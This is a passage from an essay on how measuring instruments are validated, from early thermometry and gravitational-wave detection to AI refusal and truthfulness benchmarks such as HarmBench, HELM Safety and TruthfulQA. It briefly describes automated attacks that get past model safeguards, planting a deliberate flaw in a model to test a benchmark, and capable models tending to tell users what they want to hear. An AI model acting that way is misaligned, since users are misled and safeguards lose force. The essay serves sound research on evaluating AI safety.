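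De Luc also tried to find out which liquid was best. He reasoned that equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water should make a mixture halfway between them, which was 40 on his scale of 80 degrees. A mercury thermometer read 38.6 at this point, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2. De Luc decided that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, and this was no more secure than the assumption about mercury he used it to justify. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that such mixtures are hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they are cooler. To settle the matter by experiment, they would have needed a thermometer they could trust.

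### Regnault's comparability test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault asked whether thermometers of one type agree with each other when the maker varies something that shouldn't matter, such as the kind of glass. Chang calls such agreement comparability. This was an easier question than whether any thermometer gave the true temperature, which Regnault didn't try to show. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one of them is wrong, so using mercury is not enough to make a thermometer right.

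Regnault published his results in 1847. The table gives some of his readings for mercury in crystal and in ordinary glass, at temperatures that he set by an air thermometer:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
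| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The two instruments agree at 100°C because Regnault used that as one of his calibration points, but their readings diverge above it. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. He filled two of them with air at different densities, one about three-quarters as dense as the other, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees between 0 and 340°C. He announced that he would use only air thermometers above 100°C.

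The test presupposes very little about heat. Its main assumption is what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation. Chang doesn't think that logic or experience can prove this principle, but we could not regard a quantity that broke it as real. Awkwardly, Regnault's air thermometer had a mercury thermometer inside it, to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this because the tubes held little air, a mercury thermometer's error is small at the temperatures involved, and Regnault was testing only whether the final readings agreed.

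So the assumption that any mercury thermometer gives the temperature failed a test that relied on safer assumptions and didn't require a better thermometer. After 1847, anyone who used mercury at 300°C without considering the type of glass had a reason to doubt their readings that they needed to address.

The air thermometer's success is harder to interpret. Regnault didn't establish that air expands in step with temperature, and air thermometers that were all wrong in the same way would have passed his test. When he compared air with another gas, the readings differed by almost three degrees at about 320°C. If thermometers filled with that other gas had also agreed among themselves, his test could not have shown which gas to prefer. Chang accepts this limit. A conclusive result gives more assurance when the test makes few assumptions, but such a test may not produce one.

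### Using a standard in order to correct it

Thermometry advanced from such beginnings through what Chang calls epistemic iteration. Investigators start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn something, and then use what they have learned to correct the standard. Granados Mateo's example is the freezing point of mercury. Henry Cavendish designed an experiment to find it, assuming that mercury keeps contracting regularly until it freezes. He hadn't proved this, but it extended what people knew about mercury at ordinary temperatures. Claude Pouillet later measured the same point with an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer made of bismuth and copper, and several alcohol thermometers, and all of them gave about −40°C. The three types relied on different substances or effects, so a shared error would have been quite a coincidence.

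William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, went further and used Carnot's theory of heat engines to define an absolute temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid or gas. He revised the definition in light of James Joule's work on energy, and their experiments on gases then helped connect it with real gas thermometers. Physicists had relied on gas thermometers to get that far, but they could now treat them as approximations and correct them.

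This history bears on Wright's objection that no study could begin if researchers had to justify all its assumptions first. Cavendish could begin without being entitled to believe that mercury contracts regularly. He only had to treat it as a working assumption, like the doubtful tape measure in Wright's example, and let others find out whether it held. Granados Mateo says that the justification in such cases comes afterwards, from the corrections that a standard makes possible. A refusal benchmark could be justified in the same way, but only if its users build a second instrument and use it to correct the first. If they just report scores on the same 200 requests for five years, they will still be relying on a provisional standard that they haven't improved.

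### Weber's bars and the experimenters' regress

Thermometer makers agreed that there was heat to measure, but in the second case physicists disagreed about whether there was anything to detect. General relativity predicts gravitational waves, which stretch and squeeze space very slightly as they pass. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and attached crystals that would turn any vibration into an electrical signal. In 1969 he claimed to be detecting about seven pulses a day, roughly a thousand times the rate that physicists expected from general relativity, according to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2017). Six other groups looked for the waves and found none. But Weber criticised all six experiments, and Feiten notes in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that some of Weber's critics found fault with five of them.

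The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists during the dispute, and in *Changing Order* (1985) he called their problem the experimenters' regress. To find out whether gravitational waves reach the Earth, you need a good detector. You know a detector is good if it gives the correct result, but the correct result depends on whether the waves are there, which is what you built the detector to find out. Unlike Wright's regress, which leads from each presupposition to new ones, this one is circular. Safety researchers would be in the same circle if they judged a refusal benchmark by whether the safe models did well on it, and judged which models were safe by their scores on it.

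The physicists told Collins they had judged one another's experiments partly by the size of the laboratory and the experimenter's reputation, personality, and even nationality. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could have settled the question, so the community had to settle it by other means. Feiten points out a gap in this argument, since people may use bad criteria even when good ones are available.

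The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* that the community rejected Weber's results for good reasons. Weber's critics had exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's findings. Weber preferred a nonlinear method of analysis to their linear one, so they tried his method on their own data and still found nothing. Weber had also admitted to a programming error that produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and had once reported coincidences between data recorded four hours apart.

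Franklin's other main point is that the critics calibrated their detectors by putting pulses of known energy into their bars and checking whether the pulses showed up in the output. The critics could detect the pulses with their own method of analysis, but neither they nor Weber could detect them with his. This calibration seems to break the circle, because the experimenters put the pulses in themselves and so know they are there, whatever the truth about gravitational waves.

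Collins replies that calibration also relies on an assumption, that the artificial signal affects the detector in nearly the same way as the real one would. Usually this is too obvious to mention. But an electrostatic pulse pushes on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it. One researcher took this difference seriously enough to try calibrating his detector with the gravitational pull of a small rotating bar. Collins thinks Weber could have rejected even this, arguing that a nearby spinning object doesn't produce the same effect as a wave from space, and that he could have held out for longer if he had never agreed to calibrate with pulses.

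Weber did suggest other ways real waves might differ from artificial pulses, and his critics could test each one. He proposed that real pulses were longer than expected, so they searched for long pulses. He also proposed that a passing wave might release energy already stored in the bar, which would make his detector more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Ronald Drever and colleagues tested this by feeding pulses too weak to detect into their own detector for two months, to see whether stored energy would amplify them. None became detectable. By 1975 almost everyone except Weber had concluded that he was wrong.

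I think both sides are partly right. Collins is right that no calibration could have compelled Weber to give up, since he could always propose another difference between the artificial signal and the real one. But I think his critics still had good reason to disbelieve him. They had ruled out the differences that anyone had specified, and Weber would have needed a new one each time. Franklin says that strategies like these give good reasons to believe a result but don't guarantee it. He also concedes, in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the case is unusual, because in most experiments the artificial signal is clearly a fair substitute.

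### Planted signals at LIGO

LIGO, the American observatory that detected the gravitational waves Weber had failed to find, has two detectors, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Each sends laser light down two perpendicular arms and compares the travel times. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016) explain in *Validating gravitational-wave detections* how LIGO's staff plant signals by moving the mirrors to imitate the effect of a gravitational wave. The planted signal then passes through the whole system, from the mirrors to the software that searches the data. The staff plant thousands of these signals at recorded times, and a few without telling the people who analyse the data.

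In one such exercise, the organisers promised only a small number of secret signals, "possibly zero" (*All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run*, 2010). The possibility of zero matters because analysts who were sure a candidate was fake might not examine it, and analysts who were sure it was real might overlook its flaws. According to a set of slides by LIGO (2017), the method gives every scientist a reason to doubt whatever they are inclined to believe.

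The best-known case is the "Big Dog" of September 2010, named after Canis Major, the constellation it seemed to come from. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, recounts that both LIGO detectors picked up a strong signal and that Virgo, a detector in Italy, picked up a weaker one. The scientists wrote a complete journal article and voted to submit it if a sealed envelope turned out to be empty. The envelope contained a note that the signal had been planted. The exercise showed that the scientists could detect a merger of this kind, but it also exposed two problems. The team that planted the signal had used slightly out-of-date software, and the analysts disagreed about how to calculate the chance of a false alarm.

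The second problem concerns how physicists reason from the agreement of two detectors. Each detector produces occasional bursts of noise, and sometimes two bursts coincide. If the bursts occur at rates R₁ and R₂ and last for times δt₁ and δt₂, accidental coincidences occur at a rate of roughly

R ≈ R₁R₂(δt₁ + δt₂)

If each detector records one noise burst an hour, each lasting a hundredth of a second, two bursts will coincide by chance about once in twenty years. Real searches use more complicated criteria, so physicists estimate the rate by shifting one detector's data by several seconds against the other's and counting the coincidences that remain, none of which can be due to a wave arriving at both sites. For the Big Dog, they had to decide whether to leave the candidate's own signals in the shifted data, which can make a real wave look like noise, or remove them, which can make noise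 look more significant than it is. Leaving them in gave a false-alarm rate of one in 7,000 years, while a rough extrapolation without them suggested a rate about a hundred times lower.

Planted signals also show what a search would miss. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that in an earlier exercise, one of them happened to coincide with seismic activity near Livingston. A data-quality rule rejected the data from that period, so the signal didn't appear in the main list of events. When the analysts searched the rejected data, the planted signal was the only event that stood out from the background. But the organisers had already revealed the details, so the analysts never had to judge the signal without knowing it was fake.

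Collins's point about likeness still applies to these tests, though less strongly than to Weber's. The tests push a mirror, whereas a gravitational wave stretches space, and the planted signals have the shapes that theorists expect. Elder (2023), in *Black Hole Coalescence*, notes that nobody has an exact solution of Einstein's equations for two merging black holes, so physicists depend on approximate models of such mergers. If a planted signal follows one of these models, recovering it shows that the detector can find waves of that shape, but not how it would respond to others.

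After LIGO's first real detection in 2015, astronomers observed a merger of two neutron stars through both gravitational waves and light. The light provided a different kind of evidence, because telescopes have different faults from laser interferometers. Elder (2024), in *Independent Evidence in Multi-messenger Astrophysics*, argues that such independent lines of evidence help astrophysicists overcome their inability to experiment on what they study.

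More recently, LIGO has used the waves to calibrate the detector. Two very loud signals arrived, in September 2024 and February 2025, when the Hanford detector was out of adjustment. LIGO's *Astrophysical calibration using two exceptional black hole mergers* explains that the physicists worked out Hanford's error by assuming that general relativity gives the correct shape for the signals. For the first signal, the result was consistent with an ordinary calibration. For the second, they couldn't make that comparison because several sensors had not been recording. They then used the corrected data to test general relativity and found no discrepancy. This test carries some danger of circularity, since a real departure from the theory might be mistaken for a fault in the detector. The danger is limited because the physicists had calibrated Livingston and Virgo in the usual way, and because the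 method had already passed a check on the first signal.

### What this does to the regress condition

Wright's regress condition concerns only whether anyone can *justify* a presupposition from more secure ones. Regnault's test needed only secure assumptions, but it could only have refuted the claim that air expands in step with temperature, not justified it. An assumption can therefore meet the regress condition and still be open to a serious test. Wright's definition barely addresses this combination. In his example of predicting horse races with dice, the race results can both refute the method and show that it works, while he thinks no check on perception rests on more secure assumptions.

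The definition should also require people to run tests like Regnault's where they can, and entitlement should cover at most what those tests leave open. Otherwise somebody could be entitled to trust mercury thermometers simply by never comparing two of them, which isn't responsible inquiry. For a refusal benchmark, the equivalent test is to write a second set of 200 requests by the same procedure and see whether models get similar scores. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet and found that scores fell but the ranking of models held.

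How much a pass is worth depends on how likely an invalid benchmark would be to pass as well. Take the researcher who gave the validity assumption a probability of 0.7, and suppose that a valid benchmark would agree with its second version with probability 0.95, and an invalid one with probability 0.5. Then

Pr(valid | agreement) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

Disagreement would lower the probability to about 0.19. But if the same people wrote both sets using the same fifty alarming words, an invalid benchmark might agree with its second version with probability 0.9. Agreement would then raise the researcher's confidence only from 0.70 to 0.71.

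Shared faults of this kind have misled good experimenters. In the 1660s Christiaan Huygens found that water free of dissolved air stayed up in a tube inside his air pump, when it should have dropped as the pump removed the surrounding air. *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* recounts how Robert Hooke got the same result in London in 1663 with a different pump. Robert Boyle still suspected that the pump had left enough air to support three or four feet of water. When the physicist Michael Nauenberg repeated the experiment with a modern pump, in work published in 2015, the water fell once the pressure was low enough. The two early pumps had agreed because neither was strong enough. Nauenberg estimates that they left more than 0.15 of an atmosphere, which would hold up about five feet of water.

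Instruments with quite different faults can agree and still not measure the quantity their users have in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* treats measuring the intended quantity as a separate requirement, which measurements meet by fitting background theory about that quantity. Kelvin had a theory of heat to connect his scale with gas thermometers, but nobody has a comparable theory of a model's willingness to refuse. Two refusal benchmarks that agree might therefore both be measuring, say, how cautiously a developer has trained its models to talk about chemistry.

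Researchers can also imitate LIGO by planting flaws in models and checking whether a test finds them. For the refusal benchmark, they could train a model to help with any harmful request that avoids the fifty words, and see whether the model's score falls. If it doesn't, the benchmark misses a flaw they know is there. If it does, they still have to ask Collins's question, whether the flaws models acquire in ordinary training are enough like the planted one.

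## HarmBench: does a refusal score measure one thing?

HarmBench is a real collection of harmful requests, much like the invented set of 200. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues built it to compare ways of attacking language models with ways of defending them (*HarmBench*, 2024). People also use it to compare models. Stanford's AIMS lab, which studies AI measurement, describes it on its *HarmBench* page as a measure of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Reading a score that way assumes that models have one general willingness to refuse. In October 2026, Christopher Stewart and colleagues tested this assumption in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* using only the published scores, without needing a better measure of refusal, just as Regnault didn't need a better thermometer.

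### What HarmBench asks and how HELM scores it

To write the requests, Mazeika and colleagues started from the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies and looked for things that most people wouldn't want a public chatbot to do. Of the 510 requests, 400 consist only of text:

- 200 standard requests ask for something harmful directly, such as a program that secretly records what someone types.
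- 100 contextual requests come with background material. One gives a profile of a voter and asks for an email persuading her that a party stuffed ballot boxes.
- 100 copyright requests ask the model to reproduce protected text.

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's willingness from its ability. For standard and contextual requests, a model fails if it clearly tries to help, even if its code doesn't work. For copyright requests, a program checks whether the protected text appears in the answer, so a small model that would recite a novel if it could still passes if it never memorised the novel. Attacks on copyright requests succeeded more often against the largest models, and Mazeika and colleagues suspected that the smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text. Anyone who read their paper in 2024 had a reason to doubt that the copyright requests measure willingness alone.

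HarmBench's original procedure disguises the requests with attack methods and grades the answers with a specially trained classifier. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, sends the requests undisguised and has two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade each answer on a five-point scale. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) explain in *HELM Safety* that they chose these two partly because other models refused to grade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73 per cent of one model's HarmBench answers.

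The HarmBench score is the average of the two judges' grades over all the requests. HELM averages this score with those from four other benchmarks to produce its overall safety score. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) used the overall scores as an indicator to compare AI companies. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 overall and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.84. On HarmBench they scored 0.98 and 0.40, while their averages on the other four were 0.98 and 0.95. HarmBench therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in their overall scores.

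### Saturation

The other benchmarks contribute so little because they are saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish the models. Stewart and colleagues looked at the four HELM datasets that might measure willingness to refuse. The mean pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on three of them (AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest). It was 0.67 on HarmBench, so HarmBench was the only one they could analyse item by item.

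A saturated benchmark may still be a good measure for weaker models and, if it is long enough, may give some information about strong ones. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on 1,000 AnthropicRedTeam prompts. But a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe answers and 0.999 means one, which is a real difference in behaviour on those prompts. HarmBench is also getting easier for the best models. In the same study, 19 models scored at least 0.95 on it, and the AIMS lab already lists it as saturated.

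### Item response theory

Passing more standard requests than contextual ones doesn't show that the two types measure different things. The contextual ones might measure the same willingness and just be harder. To tell these possibilities apart, Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for analysing exams. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that AI model i passes item j:

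P(i passes j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the AI model's ability, which on HarmBench would be its willingness to refuse. The item's difficulty, bⱼ, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, aⱼ, measures how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point.

A request for a phishing email might have difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. A model with ability 1 would then pass with probability 0.73, and a model with ability 0 with probability 0.27. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.56 and 0.44, and the item would be much less useful for telling which model was more willing to refuse. Very easy items are also of little use for this. With difficulty −3 and discrimination 1, the two models pass with probabilities 0.98 and 0.95, as they might on a saturated benchmark.

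If all the discriminations are positive, a model with more ability than another must be more likely to pass *every* item. Real models can break this rule. Suppose model A passes 180 of the 200 standard requests and 40 of the 100 copyright requests, while model B passes 140 and 80. Both pass 220 of the 300 requests, a score of 73 per cent. But A would need more ability than B to explain the standard results and less to explain the copyright results. A statistician can handle this by giving each model two abilities, called dimensions, one for each type of request.

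### One dimension or several

Stewart and colleagues had 81 models' answers to 398 items, after losing two items when they converted the grades into passes and fails. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and used each one to predict the hidden responses. They did this for five random splits. Their main measure of error was log-loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting a pass with probability 0.67, the overall pass rate, would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

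| Statistical model | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch (all items discriminate equally) | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, any item may depend on any dimension | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Two-parameter, one dimension for each type of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, one dimension for each topic | 7 | 0.255 |

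The three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of passing each item. On an exam, this minimum allows for guessing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted similar models to eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). They say the minimum may allow for lenient judges on HarmBench.

The figure of 0.470 makes a one-dimensional model look worse than it is. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the two-parameter model should fit the training responses at least as well. But the statistics Stewart and colleagues report imply that it fitted them much worse, with a training log-loss of about 0.47 against 0.31 for the Rasch model. The fitting procedure evidently failed to find the best parameter values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that such fits are usually unstable when there are many items and few models. They picked the 25 most discriminating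 HarmBench items using half of their models, and these items kept only 38 per cent of their discrimination in the other half. Adding constraints to the fit raised this to 76 per cent.

The fairer comparison is between the best one-dimensional model, with a log loss of 0.322, and the three-dimensional model, with 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the observed responses rises from 0.72 to 0.77. The improvement is modest, but it appeared in all five splits. It isn't due to extra flexibility, since the three-dimensional model has 1,039 fitted quantities and the one-dimensional, three-parameter model has 1,275. A model with seven dimensions, one for each of HarmBench's topics, such as cybercrime and misinformation, predicts hardly any better than the one with three.

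Copyright is the most clearly distinct category. A model's ability on standard requests correlates at 0.785 with its ability on contextual requests, but its copyright ability correlates at only 0.451 with the first and 0.603 with the second. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a text depends mostly on having memorised it. That fits the original suspicion about small models, though HELM uses judges in place of the program that looked for the protected text. If the judges can't tell a real passage from an invented one, memorisation matters less to HELM's scores, and something else must explain the low correlations.

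Stewart and colleagues then removed the copyright items to test whether one dimension was enough for the rest. A model with two dimensions, for standard and contextual requests, had a log-loss of 0.278, against 0.293 for one dimension. Two dimensions did better in all five splits, but the difference is small, equivalent to assigning the observed outcomes a typical probability of 0.76 rather than 0.75. The one-dimensional model was the two-parameter version, which had fitted the full dataset badly, and they didn't report Rasch or three-parameter results without copyright. Stewart and colleagues say the result doesn't establish two distinct constructs. The case for separating copyright from the rest is considerably stronger.

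### Matching models from different developers

If a model's answers depend only on a single willingness to refuse, then equally willing models should be equally likely to refuse a given request, whoever built them. Differential item functioning occurs when people or models from different groups have the same ability but different chances of passing an item. For example, a maths question about cricket scores may be harder for American pupils than for English pupils who are equally good at maths. In *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs calls it a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias, so a flagged item needs a closer look before anyone calls it unfair.

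Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated ability, then compared the two groups' odds of passing each item within each band. Suppose that in the middle band eight of ten OpenAI models pass an item, but only one of four Anthropic models does. The odds are 4 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 3 for Anthropic, a ratio of 12. The procedure combines such comparisons across the three bands.

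With 398 items, some large ratios will occur by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the developer made no difference, and recorded the most extreme result in each. They flagged a real item only if its result was more extreme than 95 per cent of these. They flagged 13 items when they matched models on overall ability, but only one when they matched them separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability.

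Models A and B, for example, have the same total score, so an analysis based on total scores treats them as equally able, although A does better on standard requests and B does better on copyright requests. If one developer's models resemble A and another's resemble B, each type of item will appear to favour one of the two developers. Comparing models that do equally well on copyright requests removes the apparent favouritism on those items.

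The fall from 13 to 1 depends partly on the strict cutoff. Stewart and colleagues also report counts for a looser cutoff, which judges each item separately and would flag about 20 of the 398 items by chance. With that cutoff, the count falls from 94 to 50, so developers may still differ on particular requests of the same type. Matching within types can also hide real differences, because it estimates a model's ability from the same items being tested. For example, if a developer trained its models to refuse nearly all copyright requests, the method would count most of the effect as copyright ability.

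A difference in average scores is not enough to produce flags. Models available only through their developers' services had an average pass rate of 0.776, compared with 0.507 for models with downloadable weights. The strict cutoff flagged no items in this comparison, even with models matched on overall ability.

### Are the audit's assumptions more secure?

Following Borsboom's account of validity, Stewart and colleagues derived two predictions that should hold if willingness to refuse exists and alone determines the answers. One dimension should predict the answers about as well as several, and models of equal ability from different developers should pass the same items at the same rates. They could check both predictions without observing willingness separately.

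Response patterns have also exposed faults in benchmarks whose answers are easier to verify. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ranked the questions in seven benchmarks by how strongly the response patterns suggested a wrong answer key. A question was suspicious if more able models were less likely to give the answer in the key. Strong AI models then re-examined the keys, and 95 per cent of those for the 200 most suspicious questions were wrong. This shows that answers alone can reveal a lot about what is wrong with a benchmark, but it doesn't validate a test for the number of dimensions.

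The HarmBench audit relies on HELM's two judges, which may make mistakes, but so does HELM's HarmBench score. The answers reflect more than one trait if the judges grade well, but if they grade badly, perhaps by treating copyright requests inconsistently, the score mixes the models' behaviour with the judges' errors. Blaming the judges therefore does little to support the claim that the score measures one trait. The finding applies only to HELM's version of HarmBench, because Stewart and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis with the original attacks and classifier.

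The pass threshold is a weaker point. Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it the top grade, whereas HELM gives partial credit. If one developer's models often respond to contextual requests with general advice about persuasion, and one judge gives these answers four out of five, the strict threshold counts them as failures. This could make contextual requests look like a separate dimension. Someone who trusts HELM's score need not accept this threshold, but the responses are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis with a different one.

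The sample also raises difficulties, because the 81 models are those that happened to be on the leaderboard with complete data, and many are closely related. Claude Opus 4, for example, appears twice, with and without extended reasoning. When the researchers hid some of one version's answers, the other version's answers to the same items could still be in the training data. A statistical model with several dimensions may be better at exploiting such similarities, so the size of its advantage is hard to interpret. Still, if models from one family share habits about which requests to refuse, their answers depend on something besides a general willingness.

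The number of dimensions also depends on which models are tested. If all developers adopted the same policy on copyright, one dimension might be enough for the next 81 models. A later audit could therefore find it more or less reasonable to treat the refusal score as a measure of one trait, even if HarmBench itself had not changed.

For copyright, the audit's assumptions are better supported than the claim it tests. Several analyses agree, the improvement in prediction is consistent, and the difference in how models pass these items was known from the start. A researcher who knows this is no longer entitled to treat the whole HarmBench score as a measure of one willingness to refuse, because the no-contrary-evidence condition fails. It is less clear whether standard and contextual requests measure different things, because the evidence is a small difference that might disappear with another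 threshold or a better one-dimensional fit.

### Using the score to rank models

HELM's designers could reply that a useful score doesn't have to measure a single trait. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and petrol, which don't all rise for the same reason. A HarmBench score could likewise be an index of how often a model declines the requests on a particular list. Stewart and colleagues accept that such a composite can rank models well enough for some purposes. Kaiyom and colleagues say that HELM's overall score can't be used to designate a model as safe.

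The AIMS lab's analysis gives this defence some support. The lab fitted the one-dimensional Rasch model to HELM's HarmBench data and tested it on held-out responses. For a random pair of one passing and one failing response, the Rasch model gave the passing response a higher probability of passing about 92 per cent of the time. Some of this accuracy comes from differences in item difficulty rather than differences between AI models. Spagliardi and colleagues also found that one-dimensional ability estimates rank AI models in almost the same order as raw scores do, which is expected because both summarise the same answers.

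People who use an index have to justify its weights. HarmBench gives copyright a quarter of the total, and a parent worried about dangerous advice would probably give it less. Large differences between models remain when the weights change this way. If we treat HELM's scores as pass rates on 400 requests, Grok-4's 0.40 means 160 passes. Even if those included all 100 copyright requests, Grok-4 would have passed only 60 of the other 300. GPT-5's 0.98 means eight failures, so it must have passed at least 292 of those 300.

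A small difference in score may disappear or reverse when copyright requests are excluded. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.66, equivalent to 260 and 264 passes out of 400. Depending on how each did on copyright, Gemini could have passed anywhere from 160 to 260 of the other requests, and Llama anywhere from 164 to 264. We therefore can't tell from these scores which one refuses more requests for dangerous help.

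The ranking can also change when models are attacked. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on HarmBench with and without an automated attack that adds text meant to get past a model's safeguards. On the plain requests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.898 and the smaller of two Llama 3 models scored 0.727. Under attack, GPT-4 Turbo fell to 0.602, below the Llama model's 0.630. HELM's ordinary HarmBench scores therefore support claims only about plain requests, although Mazeika and colleagues designed the benchmark to test more than that.

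Separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright requests would avoid most of the weighting problem. There is also some independent evidence that HarmBench without its copyright requests measures something stable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 HarmBench items, which suggests they left copyright out. Ability on those items correlated at 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, another refusal benchmark. But models that did well on these two benchmarks tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77).

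Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the shared trait "refusal strictness", so a high score on the standard requests is evidence that a model is strict, not that it recognises harm.

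## TruthfulQA and the surveys: evidence about safety benchmarks as a class

The audit of HarmBench examined the benchmark request by request. Few safety benchmarks have been audited that closely, so a researcher choosing one usually has to rely on evidence about safety benchmarks in general. Some researchers have compared safety scores with measures of general ability to see whether the two differ. Others have read hundreds of benchmark papers and counted how many define and defend what they measure. TruthfulQA is a useful case for both approaches because its designers did more than most to defend it, yet it became a leading example of a safety benchmark that may measure something other than truthfulness.

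### How TruthfulQA works

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was designed to measure how truthfully language models answer questions. It concentrates on one source of error, called imitative falsehoods. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and people often write that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, so a model that predicts text well may repeat the claim. Larger models should produce more of these falsehoods, even though they should make fewer mistakes of other sorts, such as multiplying two large numbers wrongly.

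Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. They threw out the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model, making 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories.

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. "No comment" is therefore truthful, and a model that always gave that answer would score 100 per cent, as would a model that refused every request on a refusal benchmark. TruthfulQA therefore also records whether each answer is informative. The best model was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, and both truthful and informative on 21 per cent. A person with internet access scored 94 and 87 per cent. Larger models were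 generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest explained what a mirror is.

These results could also have arisen because the questions were oddly worded in ways that happened to cause errors in large models. To test this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in their questions, turning them into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did *better* on these. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. An outside researcher chose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the answer key on seven. Lin and colleagues also warned that a high score doesn't show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field, in long pieces of writing or in extended conversations.

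### Correlating safety with capability

Three years later the trend had reversed. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that more capable models did better on TruthfulQA, and they suspected that the score was mostly measuring capability, meaning general knowledge and reasoning. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as maths problems and medical exam questions, and rescale each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1.
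2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that spreads the models out most. If zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and wⱼ is the weight, the model's capability score is cᵢ = Σ wⱼzᵢⱼ.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by safety score, and calculate Spearman's correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

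They did the same with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. In the table, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 | 0.816 |
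| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.499 | −0.316 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.668 | −0.668 |

Results on the sycophancy benchmark differ from those on TruthfulQA, because the more capable models in this group were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

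TruthfulQA correlates with the capability score at 0.812, almost as closely as the benchmarks that went into it. That score, the first component, accounts for 70.8 per cent of the variance in those benchmarks, so a typical one correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. The 0.812 is imprecise because it is based on only 26 models. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.91, and it assumes the models are independent, although several come from the same families.

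Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate highly with general capabilities. They warn of safetywashing, in which a developer trains a larger model, reports its higher scores and presents them as progress on safety. They also mention the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two constructs differ because they have different names.

### What a high correlation leaves open

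TruthfulQA scores could correlate with capability without measuring it, just as readings on a bathroom scale correlate with height because tall people tend to be heavier. The benchmark may measure capability rather than truthfulness, or truthfulness may improve as models become more capable. The correlation could also have a common cause. Developers who spend more on training may also spend more on correcting false answers, or may train on more web pages that discuss TruthfulQA.

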